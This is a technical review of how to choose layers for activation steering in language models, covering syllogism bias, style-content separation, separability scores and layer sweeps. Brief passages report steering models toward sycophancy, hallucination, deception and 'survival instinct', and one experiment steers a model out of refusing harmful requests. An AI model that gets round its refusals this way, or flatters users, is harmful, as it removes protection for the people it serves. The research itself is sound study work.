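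| Valid | All parcels are packages. All packages are objects. So all parcels are objects. | All parcels are objects. All objects are planets. So all parcels are planets. |
| Invalid | All parcels are objects. All packages are objects. So all parcels are packages. | All parcels are objects. All planets are objects. So all parcels are planets. |

Language models often call an argument valid because they find its conclusion plausible. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies this bias in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used 24 logical schemes to build about 16,000 arguments, covering every combination of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. They trained one linear probe for validity and another for plausibility. Both probes performed best in the third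 quarter of the layers (layers 16 to 23 in a 32-layer model), and the researchers later steered in that quarter, at the last token of the prompt.

The probes for form and content peak in the same range of layers, which makes it hard to choose a layer by separability. Form and content could still lie in perpendicular directions and not overlap, but the paper doesn't report the cosine between them. It also doesn't report a layer sweep, so the experiments can't show whether the third quarter was better than any other.

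Steering reduced the content effect, an average of the accuracy gaps between the kinds of argument. In Llama 3.2 1B, the effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4 points, while accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%. No fixed steering strength helped in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B.

The best strengths suggest that the vector did something other than separate form from content. Valentino and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average activation on arguments the model got wrong from the average on those it got right. The best strength was negative in both Llama 3.2 1B (−0.9) and Qwen 2.5 7B (−1.5), although one would expect a positive strength to help. They found that negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones on invalid arguments.

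An imbalance in the examples could explain this. If a model wrongly rejects many valid arguments, the arguments it gets wrong are mostly valid, while those it gets right include more invalid ones. The vector then points partly from "valid" to "invalid", and subtracting it corrects the model's tendency to reject.

Their improved method, K-CAST, uses this. It finds the stored training activations most similar to the current one, takes a majority vote among them on whether the argument is valid, and uses the result to set the sign of the steering strength. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. But K-CAST in effect reads validity from the activations and pushes the model toward that answer. Its success shows that the activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use, which is a weaker result than showing that steering can change form while leaving content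 alone.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the content out of the target instead. They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with abstract versions, such as "All A are B", and trained a small network at each chosen layer to predict an abstract activation from the ordinary one. To choose the layers, they matched each syllogism with an abstract example of the same validity and one of the opposite validity, and averaged the cosine between the two abstract activations:

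s(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ cos(a⁺, a⁻)

They steered where s was lowest, which was layers 18 to 22 in Qwen-2.5-7B (normalised depth 0.67 to 0.81) and layers 13 to 17 in Mistral-7B (0.42 to 0.55). The two ranges of normalised depth don't overlap.

As with the empathetic and formal directions, a low cosine doesn't guarantee good separation. Suppose the activations of a valid and an invalid argument are (10, 1) and (10, −1) at one layer, and (2, 1) and (2, −1) at another. The distance between them is 2 at both layers, but the cosine is 0.98 at the first and 0.60 at the second, because the part that all the activations share is smaller at the second. Subtracting each layer's average activation before computing the cosine would remove this problem.

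The matched examples can also differ in logical scheme, which adds a difference unrelated to validity. A useful control would be to measure the cosine between two arguments of the same validity but different schemes. If that cosine also falls at the same layers, the dip in s isn't specific to validity.

The intervention worked well on syllogisms. Maraia and colleagues compute a score by multiplying accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments whose plausibility agrees with their validity and those where the two conflict. The average score over six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. It also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, although the networks were trained only on English, so the effect doesn't depend on English wording.

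Recalled facts suffered, however. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in subjects such as geography, biology and world history fell more with increasing strength than accuracy in abstract algebra and formal logic. It would be wrong to expect the same from a style vector, because this method replaces part of the activation:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αâ

Here â is the predicted abstract activation. If h has a component of 4 along some fact's direction and â has none, blending with α = 0.5 halves the component to 2. Adding a perpendicular style vector would leave it at 4. The fall in factual accuracy is therefore evidence that blending toward content-free targets can reduce accuracy, but much weaker evidence that adding a tone vector would.

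The design of the syllogism experiment suits the comparison of style and facts better than its subject matter does. Plausibility is close to the truth of a statement, although a probe for it could again rely on familiar word pairs. Validity is much less like style, because the model has to work it out from how two premises fit together, whereas the exclamation mark in an informal message is already in the input.

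### Style and content in images

Research on image models is closer to this subject, since a picture of a cat can be in the style of Van Gogh or Seurat. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* examined a large model that processes images and text together, and found that its image encoder keeps strong information about style throughout, while content becomes easier to distinguish in deeper layers. The language pathway then strengthens content further and weakens style, and prompts shift this balance only modestly.

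Style could remain strong in the late layers of a text model, as sentiment did in probes of Alpaca-7B, even if it is weak there in models that answer questions about pictures. A picture's brushwork is seldom relevant to those questions, whereas formality affects the choice of each word when a model writes a formal letter.

*Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a poster from the University of Toronto, describes the measurement most like the one needed for text. It combines objects with 1,000 artistic styles, so each object appears in many styles and each style on many objects. It trains two linear maps on the same summary vector at each of the 12 layers of several image models, one for the object and one for the style.

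In late layers, an image's nearest neighbour by raw cosine similarity had the same style less than 1% of the time. Applying the trained style map raised this to about 88%. The style information was still present, but differences in content had obscured it, much as a few dominant directions obscured emotion in Wang and colleagues' raw activations.

When the style map picked a neighbour with the wrong style, that neighbour showed the same kind of object more often in deeper layers and with larger maps. The poster's explanation is that content leaks into the style map. The increase could also be a side effect of better accuracy. Suppose a weak map makes 100 mistakes, 20 within the same object class, and a stronger one makes 30, with 15 in the same class. The share of same-class mistakes rises from 20% to 50%, although their number falls. Counting same-class mistakes per image instead of per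 mistake would distinguish leakage from this effect.

Whether style and content count as separate also depends on which transformations are allowed before measuring them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests whether image models have distinct subspaces for style and content under three increasingly flexible transformations: reordering the neurons, rotating the space, or applying any invertible transformation. The last is too permissive for judging whether a style vector is safe. In the earlier four-message example, the style and day directions had a cosine of 0.6, but an invertible transformation can make them perpendicular. This would remove the measured overlap without changing the model's later layers.

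*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the layer at which steering worked best for each visual concept. In Gemma 3, the best layers for entities formed two clusters. The distributions of best layers for entities, visual style, emotion and abstract concepts were similar in the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions but differed between model families. This gives some support for reusing a normalised depth within a model family, but little for reusing it in another family.

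### Measuring both in the same texts

A direct test for text would use crossed messages, fit a style probe and a probe for each kind of fact at every layer, and then steer with the style vector at each layer in turn. Valentino and colleagues probed both properties but steered in only one range of layers. The Toronto poster covers both properties at every layer, but it studies images and does not include steering.

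The fact probes would need different positions. The probe for Rotterdam's country would be applied at the last token of the city's name and just before the answer, the probe for 48213 just before the number, and the truth probe at the end of the statement. At each layer, one would record how far the style vector moves each probe's score, relative to that score's distance from the threshold.

That number needs to be compared with the factual errors in the steered replies. If layers with more overlap also produce more wrong order numbers when formality changes by the same amount, the probes are useful for choosing where to steer. If errors depend mostly on changes in attention, as in the example with two order numbers, overlap at the steered layer could be almost useless for predicting them. Adjacent layers share most of their residual stream, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent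 tests. A convincing answer would need several styles and several models.

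## Picking candidate layers from separability scores

An obvious rule is to steer at the layers with the highest separability scores. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers by probe accuracy and steers at the top few. Later studies used scores that keep varying between layers after probe accuracy levels off. In some of these studies, the scores could replace most of a layer sweep.

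### Signal-to-noise ratio and steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the signal-to-noise ratio on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. Half of each dataset provided the steering vector and the ratio, and the other half measured the effect of steering. For each question they computed

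propensity = logit(desired answer) − logit(undesired answer)

where a logit is a token's output score before the softmax. Steerability is the slope of the average propensity against steering strength. If the propensity is −1 without steering, 0.5 at strength 1 and 2 at strength 2, the steerability is 1.5.

Across combinations of dataset and layer, the ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. Some datasets are easier to steer than others at every layer, and some layers are better for every dataset, so either difference could have produced the correlation. Bhattarai and Alhanai used regression to remove each difference separately and got r = 0.74 both times.

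Choosing the best layer requires ranking the layers correctly. The rank correlation that controls for the dataset is the better guide for this, because it mainly reflects differences between layers. It was lower, at 0.56, and ranged from 0.43 in Qwen 3 14B to 0.70 in Llama 3.2 3B.

Even a very high correlation between separability score and steering effect doesn't guarantee that the score can identify the best layer. Suppose the effect and the score are both zero at 10 of 30 layers. At the other 20, both vary between 0.4 and 0.6, independently of each other. The correlation over all 30 layers is about 0.96, but the score is useless for choosing among the 20 layers where steering works.

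The slope also depends on the length of the steering vector. If two layers respond equally to a push of the same size, but one has a vector twice as long, that layer will have twice the steerability. Tuning the strength at each layer would remove this difference. But vector length can't explain everything, because on the persona datasets the ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator (the squared length) alone, with one model as an exception.

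### Why a high ratio might help

Bhattarai and Alhanai built their artificial activations to explain this correlation. The ratio tracked the accuracy of the difference of means much more closely than the number of active features or the overlap between them, so they suggest that a high ratio predicts steering because it indicates an accurate vector. The median correlation within a single set-up was 0.92, about the same as overall, so this result did not come from pooling different set-ups.

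Within one set-up, though, only the random seed and the size of the difference between the groups varied. A larger difference raises the ratio and also makes the direction easier to estimate, so a strong correlation between the ratio and the vector's accuracy was almost certain. Because the data were artificial and there was no model to steer, the experiment could not test whether an accurate vector steers well.

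The vector's accuracy may also matter less in the real datasets. The safety benchmark has 11,435 questions in seven categories, so half of an average category is about 800 pairs. For 800 pairs, the earlier formula gives a cosine between the estimated and true vectors of 0.994 at a ratio of 0.1 and 0.999 at a ratio of 1. An improvement this small could hardly change the vector's effect. A high ratio may also mean that the vector is long compared with the natural scatter of the activations, so adding it once moves a text unusually far. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their results are correlations and that some third factor could drive both the ratio and steerability.

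### Three layers instead of 22

Hundia and colleagues tested the choice of layer directly. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on five behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination. A full sweep covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, which makes 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the top three took 15. They then computed how much of the possible gain each shortcut achieved:

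share = (accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

Steering Gemma-2-9B-IT toward hallucinated answers at the layer with the highest d′ raised the share of matching answers from 0.32 to 0.72. Steering at the best layer in the sweep raised it to 0.96, so the highest-d′ layer achieved 63% of the best layer's gain (0.40/0.64).

The researchers repeated the experiment with free text. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to show either a behaviour or its opposite, and used the replies as training pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered replies for the behaviour and fluency, and the researchers discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that produced more than a few broken replies. The table shows the median share across models and behaviours.

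| Task | Activations used for the vector and d′ | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

This is the most encouraging evidence for choosing layers by separability. The result for averaged activations is especially relevant to style, because averaging over the text is also the safer way to measure it. With 100 prompts per run, the top-three rule would need 1,500 generations instead of 11,000.

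In some cases, the top three layers did much worse than the best layer overall, which the medians don't show. For survival instinct in Llama-3.1-8B, using averaged activations, the best of the top three layers scored 0.50 on free text, while the best layer overall scored 0.76. For hallucination in the same model, using vectors from the last token before the reply, the best of the top three scored 0.60 and the best layer overall scored 0.97. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts per behaviour.

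The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as three random or fixed layers. If most layers between 10 and 31 work well, choosing at random from that range would achieve much of the same gain. Starting at layer 10 already excludes the early layers, where a style may be easy to detect but hard to steer.

Even when d′ is high, a style score computed from activations is a poor substitute for reading the replies. Hundia and colleagues fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two groups its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this check agreed almost perfectly with the model's actual answer for the three behaviours whose highest d′ was roughly 5 to 10, but agreement was near chance for the two with a d′ of about 2. In free text, agreement was inconsistent across behaviours and models.

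### TopoSteer: scoring the scatter instead

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that separability is the wrong thing to measure. A difference-of-means vector is the average of the differences within pairs, so they score how widely those differences scatter. At each layer, their method works as follows:

1. Rescale every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all the texts.
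2. Subtract the activation of one text in each pair from that of the other, which gives one point per pair.
3. Connect all the points with straight lines, using the smallest possible total length. This network is called a minimum spanning tree.
4. Use the total length of the lines as the layer's score.

Ignoring the rescaling, suppose three pairs differ by 3, 4 and 5 along a single axis at one layer, which gives a tree of length 2. At another layer, the pairs differ by 2, 4 and 6, which gives a tree of length 4. The steering vector is the average difference, which is 4 at both layers, but TopoSteer ranks the second layer higher.

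A separability score would rank it lower. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for discriminability, which they define as

D = B / (B + σ²W)

Here B measures the separation between the groups, W the scatter within them, and σ is a factor that multiplies the scatter. With B = 4 and W = 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers D from 0.8 to 0.5 and doubles the length of the tree.

Differences of −1, 0 and 1 also give a tree of length 2, even though their average is zero, which leaves nothing to steer with. Rescaling the coordinates makes the score depend on separation, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that greater separation lowers the score, all else being equal. A layer that contains no information about style could therefore score well.

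A single unusual pair can also determine most of a tree's length. Adding a fourth pair with a difference of 105 would lengthen the first tree from 2 to 102, and one line would account for 98% of that length. The method reports the longest line's share so users can notice such cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the score in five models on six persona tasks with yes-or-no answers. They compared it with discriminability alone, LayerNavigator (an earlier method that adds discriminability to the agreement between pairs), and a random layer from the middle third of the model. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer, in percent, after steering at one layer.

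| Model | Unsteered | Random middle layer | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
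| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Choosing a layer by discriminability beat choosing a random middle layer in only two of five models, and its average result was slightly lower. The d′ study lacks this comparison. The result suggests that some of the top-three rule's success may come from avoiding the earliest and latest layers.

The results for TopoSteer are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, TopoSteer won 10 of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator, tied one and lost four when steering at one, two or three layers at once. Those counts match the unit-length variant, which scales each pair's difference to length 1 before building the tree. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. The variant also ignores the size of the differences, which the paper says earlier scores miss.

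Most of the average advantage in the table comes from Qwen 3B. Without that model, LayerNavigator and both versions of TopoSteer average between 81.0% and 81.3%. The choice of layers had a large effect in Qwen 3B. On the conscientiousness task, steering at LayerNavigator's three layers (21 to 23) lowered the probability of the desired answer from 69.4% to 51.6%, while steering at the unit-length variant's layers (33 to 35) raised it to 84.9%.

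All these runs used a strength of 1, so a layer that needed a strength of 3 would look like a bad choice. Choosing layers by trial steering did better on average. W2S-Multi, which learns from test runs which layers suit each prompt, reached 81.3% over all the comparisons, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes for the six tasks instead of 8.4. The added time is this short because the computer can read the probability of "yes" or "no" directly. Judging the tone and facts of whole replies would take longer.

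### What the output projection can read

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa gives a reason to distrust trained probes. He used short prompts with a single correct next token, in five families: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations such as opposites, and analogies. For each family he picked one target answer, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the rest. He added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target answer's probability rose.

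In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, trained probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer in all five families, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe did best raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The difference was much smaller for arithmetic, where the increases were 0.113 and 0.130, respectively.

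Billa attributes the high accuracy to the number of dimensions (2,304). But that would inflate accuracy on the training texts, and he used cross-validation, which measures accuracy on held-out texts. Unequal groups may be a better explanation, since only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had "November" as the answer. If the probe sorted these groups without rebalancing, it could reach 97.7% by always answering "not November". So the result is good evidence against choosing a layer by accuracy, but weaker evidence against choosing one by AUC or d′, which a constant guess doesn't raise.

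Billa's own measure is the accuracy of the logit lens at each layer, the share of prompts for which its top token is the correct answer:

A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [top token of W · norm(hᵢ(ℓ)) = tᵢ]

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the activation for prompt i at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the output projection, tᵢ is the correct token, and the bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the lens predicts the correct token for 71 of 100 prompts, A is 0.71.

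The measure relies on the output projection also acting on the steering vector. If the projection maps the vector toward "November", adding the vector should make "November" more likely. This reasoning is most accurate near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform the added vector. At an early layer, a vector could act by changing what later layers compute, and the measure would not capture that effect.

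He also trained a small nonlinear network at each layer to adjust the activation before the output projection reads it. Comparing its accuracy with A gives three regimes:

| Small network | Logit lens | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | the model has not yet represented the answer, and no steering method works |
| high | low | the information is there in another form, and a difference-of-means vector fails |
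| high | high | a difference-of-means vector works |

For sequences, the network reached 91% accuracy at layer 5, where the lens was still at zero. The lens didn't reach 60% until layer 20. In all five families, the lens's accuracy stayed at zero through layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

### Is it just depth?

Over all families and layers, the rank correlation between A and the effect of steering was 0.78. However, both rise toward the end of the model, and almost anything that increases with depth would correlate with the effect of steering. Billa ran three checks on the correlation.

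After he removed the straight-line trend with layer number, the correlation (now Pearson's r) was 0.51 over all families, but for geography it was 0.37 and no longer statistically significant. A straight line is a weak control here because both curves are flat for most of the model and then jump. Two measures that are 0 up to layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 onward would still correlate perfectly after this correction, although neither could rank the last eight layers.

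He also shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle gave a correlation as high as the real one. But shuffling destroys the smooth rise with depth, so this test mainly rules out layers having no order at all.

His remaining check used only the layers where A was above zero. The correlation stayed positive in those layers, while layer number alone did not separate effective layers from ineffective ones. This check is the most useful of the three for choosing a layer because it excludes the many early layers where both quantities are zero.

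Always steering at the second-to-last layer is a tougher baseline. It had the best possible effect for sequences and analogies, nearly the best for word transformations, 92% of the best for arithmetic, and 79% for geography. For these tasks, most of the benefit came from steering late, which requires no measurement.

Billa also added small random vectors at each layer and measured how much the output scores changed per unit of the added vector's length. This sensitivity, which can be measured without labels, predicted the steering effect about as well as A did. Steering worked better where sensitivity was low, and in three of the five families sensitivity had a stronger rank correlation with the steering effect than A had (−0.99 against 0.72 for arithmetic). But activations tend to get longer with depth, and the final normalisation divides by their length, so a vector of fixed size has less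 effect at later layers. The sensitivity may therefore be mostly another measure of depth.

### Four families out of five

Steering at the layer with the highest A achieved at least 99.7% of the best steering effect for sequences, arithmetic, word transformations and analogies. However, the target for word transformations, "thin", had only four prompts, and the target for analogies, "dark", had only three. Billa lists having fewer than ten target prompts as a possible reason for a poor steering vector.

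The method achieved only 0.1% of the best effect in geography, the family closest to world knowledge, with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". The lens was most accurate at the last layer, 25, but steering worked best at layer 22. The logit lens is known to behave oddly at the last layer, and when Billa excluded that layer in another comparison, the method chose correctly for geography too. The failure is therefore better explained by the last layer than by geography.

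The tuned lens refines the lens by adding a trained correction at each layer. This makes intermediate activations easier to read, but it did not reliably identify the best layer to steer. It picked the right layer for geography, but its choices achieved only 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences, and had a slightly negative effect for arithmetic.

### Why the studies disagree

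The disagreement comes partly from the score, since d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off, and partly from the range of layers tested. Billa's strongest example against probes is that early layers are readable but not steerable. Hundia and colleagues never steered below layer 10, so they did not test whether d′ would rule out those layers.

The steering targets also differ. To change "Thursday" to "November", a vector has to alter one particular next token, which the model determines in its late layers. Sycophancy affects a whole reply, and later layers can develop it differently for different prompts. A vector at a middle layer may suit such a behaviour even if applying the output projection there doesn't yet produce relevant tokens.

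One of Billa's experiments supports this. He steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests, a behaviour with no single correct token. Instead of A, he measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separated along the refusal direction. At layer 0, this direction classified 65% of the prompts correctly and steering did nothing, while at layer 13 it classified all of them correctly and steering made the model comply. Across the eight layers he steered, separability correlated with the effect of steering at 0.945. A graded separability score therefore worked well in the experiment most like style steering, but results from eight layers ordered by depth aren't enough to tell whether the score was any better than depth alone.

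Steering strength may account for some of the rest. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at every layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used one. With a single strength, the choice of layer also affects how much the steering changes the activations, because the length of the difference-of-means vector varies from layer to layer.

### From behaviours to formality

For the parcel messages, the evidence supports computing d′ at every layer from averaged activations, then testing the three highest-scoring layers at five strengths each, for 15 runs. These layers will often be neighbours, such as 18, 19 and 20, which share most of their residual stream. Taking the highest-scoring layer from each of three separate regions would test a wider range of layers in the same number of runs. Adding a fixed middle layer would take five more runs and show whether choosing layers by d′ works better than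 using a default.

No study described here has tested this rule on tone or formality. The free-text experiments by Hundia and colleagues come closest, but behaviours such as sycophancy involve a reply's claims as much as its style. Nguyen and colleagues call style a promising direction for future work and suggest that its signals may be diffuse and vary by layer.

The logit-lens measure needs more adaptation, since a formal reply has no single correct next token. Billa included a sentiment family, in which the answer was the word "positive" or "negative". The lens gave the correct word for at most 13% of the prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.019. But Konen and colleagues changed the sentiment of whole replies without difficulty, which is a different task from naming a sentiment. Billa suggests adding up the probability of all tokens that fit a concept, which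 for formality might include "regret" and "dispatched", but he has not tested this systematically.

None of these scores accounts for facts either. Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, changed little after steering. It changed least in Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B, where TopoSteer had raised the probability of the desired answer by slightly more than one point at most, so there was hardly any steering to cause damage. MMLU also doesn't test whether a reply repeats a number from the prompt.

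Billa's London-to-Paris steering made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in Paris when applied at layer 22, where some of the answers were readable with the lens, but the same method had no effect at layer 13, where none were. If a formality vector happens to overlap with the direction for a city, that overlap might do the most damage to factual answers in late layers.

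## Testing the candidates by steering at each layer

Scores such as d′ can narrow 32 layers to a few candidates, but only steering at each candidate shows whether it makes replies more formal. Researchers have also used layer sweeps to test the assumption behind such scores, that a property is easiest to change at the layer where it is easiest to detect.

### How to run a fair sweep

A sweep is misleading if one layer gets a bigger push or luckier prompts than another. This procedure guards against both:

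1. Compute a separate formality direction v at each layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Steer at one layer at a time, with a vector whose length is a fixed share of the activation's length ‖h‖: h′ = h + α‖h‖v.
3. Repeat each run with random directions of the same length.
4. Try several values of α at every layer.
5. Pick the best layer on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

Each layer needs its own steering vector because one taken from layer 20 would favour layer 20 and its neighbours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that the shift from a vector added at an early layer did not turn into the later layers' own vectors as it passed through the model.

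Comparisons between layers also depend on how the steering strength is scaled. With α = 0.12, the added vector has a length of 6 where activations have a length of 50, and 12 where they have a length of 100. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead set the strength so that steering moves the mean activation of texts without a property to the mean of texts with it. Suppose the informal and formal means are 5 apart at the layer with shorter activations and 30 apart at the other. Then α = 0.12 moves a text 1.2 times the distance between the means at the layer with shorter activations, but only 0.4 times at the other. One solution is to compare layers at their best strengths, as Hundia and colleagues did, provided the replies stay equally fluent.

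Random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all, but they can be too weak a control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Llama model toward translating English into Spanish and a Qwen model toward putting verbs in the past tense. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. For formality, a vector for an unrelated topic would be a stricter control than a random one.

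Choosing a layer and estimating its effect require separate prompts, because the highest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. If steering had a true effect of 0.10 at all 28 layers of a model, with independent errors of 0.05, the highest-scoring layer would show an effect of about 0.20 on average. Measuring that layer again on new prompts would give an estimate of about 0.10.

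### Three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues tested steering at each layer of three models that handle text, sound and images. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for neutral samples from the mean for an emotion, then removed the two directions along which all the activations varied most. An emotion classifier scored the steered replies. Testing Qwen2.5-Omni-7B alone took 16,800 generations, covering every combination of 28 layers, three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds.

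| Model | Best layer for probes (normalised depth) | Best layer for steering (normalised depth) | Gap in layers | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The classifier's score rose most at layer 18 for joy (by 0.194), layer 17 for anger (by 0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (by 0.040).

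Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if the two curves had a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. Qwen failed the correlation test, so they relied mainly on the distance between peaks for the other two models. All three models had peaks at least five layers apart, though none had a correlation below 0.30. Layers where probes worked better still tended to be somewhat better for steering.

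The distance between the probing and steering peaks is also less informative when one curve is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering. The maximum was about 0.56, so the remaining 5% amounts to three or four of the 125 test texts. Choosing the earliest layer within 5% of the best probe accuracy would have picked layer 20 in Qwen, but it would have failed in MiniCPM, where probe accuracy peaked at layer 10 and steering at layer 19.

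### Twenty-six times, or seven

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report comes from these results for joy in Qwen:

| Layers steered | Rise in joy score | 95% confidence interval | Rise with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |

Steering layer 18 alone has 7.2 times the effect of steering layer 27 alone, though both intervals include zero. Adding three more layers to layer 18 multiplies the effect by a further 3.6. These ratios support Wang and colleagues' argument that the position of the layers matters more than their number. But moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds only 0.13 to the joy score, while the three extra layers add 0.40. The ratios are also unstable because the effect at layer 27 may well be zero.

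The four-layer run applied steering at full strength at each layer. Repeating it with a quarter of the strength at each layer would show how much of the gain came from spreading the steering across layers and how much came from using more of it in total.

The full sweep is better evidence that layer 27 is a poor choice, because it used 100 generations per setting and found almost no effect at any of the last three layers. It is less convincing about sadness and anger. When GPT-5.5 rated 150 replies per emotion, all steered at four layers, joy rose by 0.246, but sadness and anger rose by only 0.023 and 0.024.

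### A band that fits every model?

Wang and colleagues call the range of steering peaks, from 0.48 to 0.74 of model depth, an architectural invariant and recommend steering there in other models. Three models are weak evidence for this claim, because three depths picked at random would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six. Excluding the first and last layers, where steering did nothing in Qwen, raises the chance to about one in three.

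The evidence from MiniCPM is especially weak. Steering it toward joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together raised the score by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, whereas the matching experiment in Phi-4 raised it by 0.415. If steering at four layers spread around MiniCPM's peak at layer 19 has almost no effect, that peak may only be the highest of 36 noisy values. Without MiniCPM, the band depends on Phi-4 and Qwen, which lie at its two ends.

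Other sweeps have found peaks outside the band. In an early sweep, Turner and colleagues computed a vector for weddings by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings". Steering GPT-2-XL with this vector worked even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the generated texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

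Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They added the vector while the model read a conversation, then asked it whether the behaviour was present. Probes detected the three behaviours best at layers 12, 19 and 20. Steering shifted the yes-or-no answers most in earlier blocks for two of them:

| Model | Steered toward | Measured by | Best layers | Normalised depth |
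|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | weddings | words in the generated text | 6 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | sycophancy or high stakes | the model's yes-or-no answer | 6–10 | 0.19–0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | deception | the model's yes-or-no answer | 11–15 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Phi-4, MiniCPM and Qwen | emotions | a classifier on the generated text | 15, 19 and 20 | 0.48–0.74 |

The tasks may explain part of the difference. Adding a "weddings" vector at an early layer is much like adding the word to the prompt, and later layers can then develop the topic. No single word would do the same for formality.

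The results depend on how steering is scored. Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write its own replies to false claims about arithmetic. With a difference-of-means vector at a strength of 1, an AI judge's sycophancy score rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. The yes-or-no measure moved in the opposite direction, to −0.92, where 1 would mean a full shift toward sycophancy. The judge's coherence score was only 4.17, down from 9.21 at a strength of 0.5. A sweep for tone should therefore score whole replies for both formality and fluency. The same replies can be reused later to check the facts.

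### Why late layers may respond less

To explain their result, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the word for an emotion, such as "joy", through Qwen's layers. Its median rank among possible next tokens was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. They conclude that the model has selected a word by layer 23, and that steering works best shortly before then, when the model clearly represents the emotion but has not yet selected the word.

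The timing is approximate. The paper puts the steering peak at layer 19, just before probe accuracy levels off at layer 20, but its sweep peaked at layer 18 with α = 0.08 and at layer 20 with α = 0.12. The lens analysis also covers only one model and doesn't intervene on the commitment itself.

A vector added at a late layer can still change the output if it points toward a particular word in the output projection. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering toward a particular next token worked best near the end of the model. A joy vector averaged over whole texts may not point strongly toward any suitable word, so it may need later layers to turn the emotion into a word.

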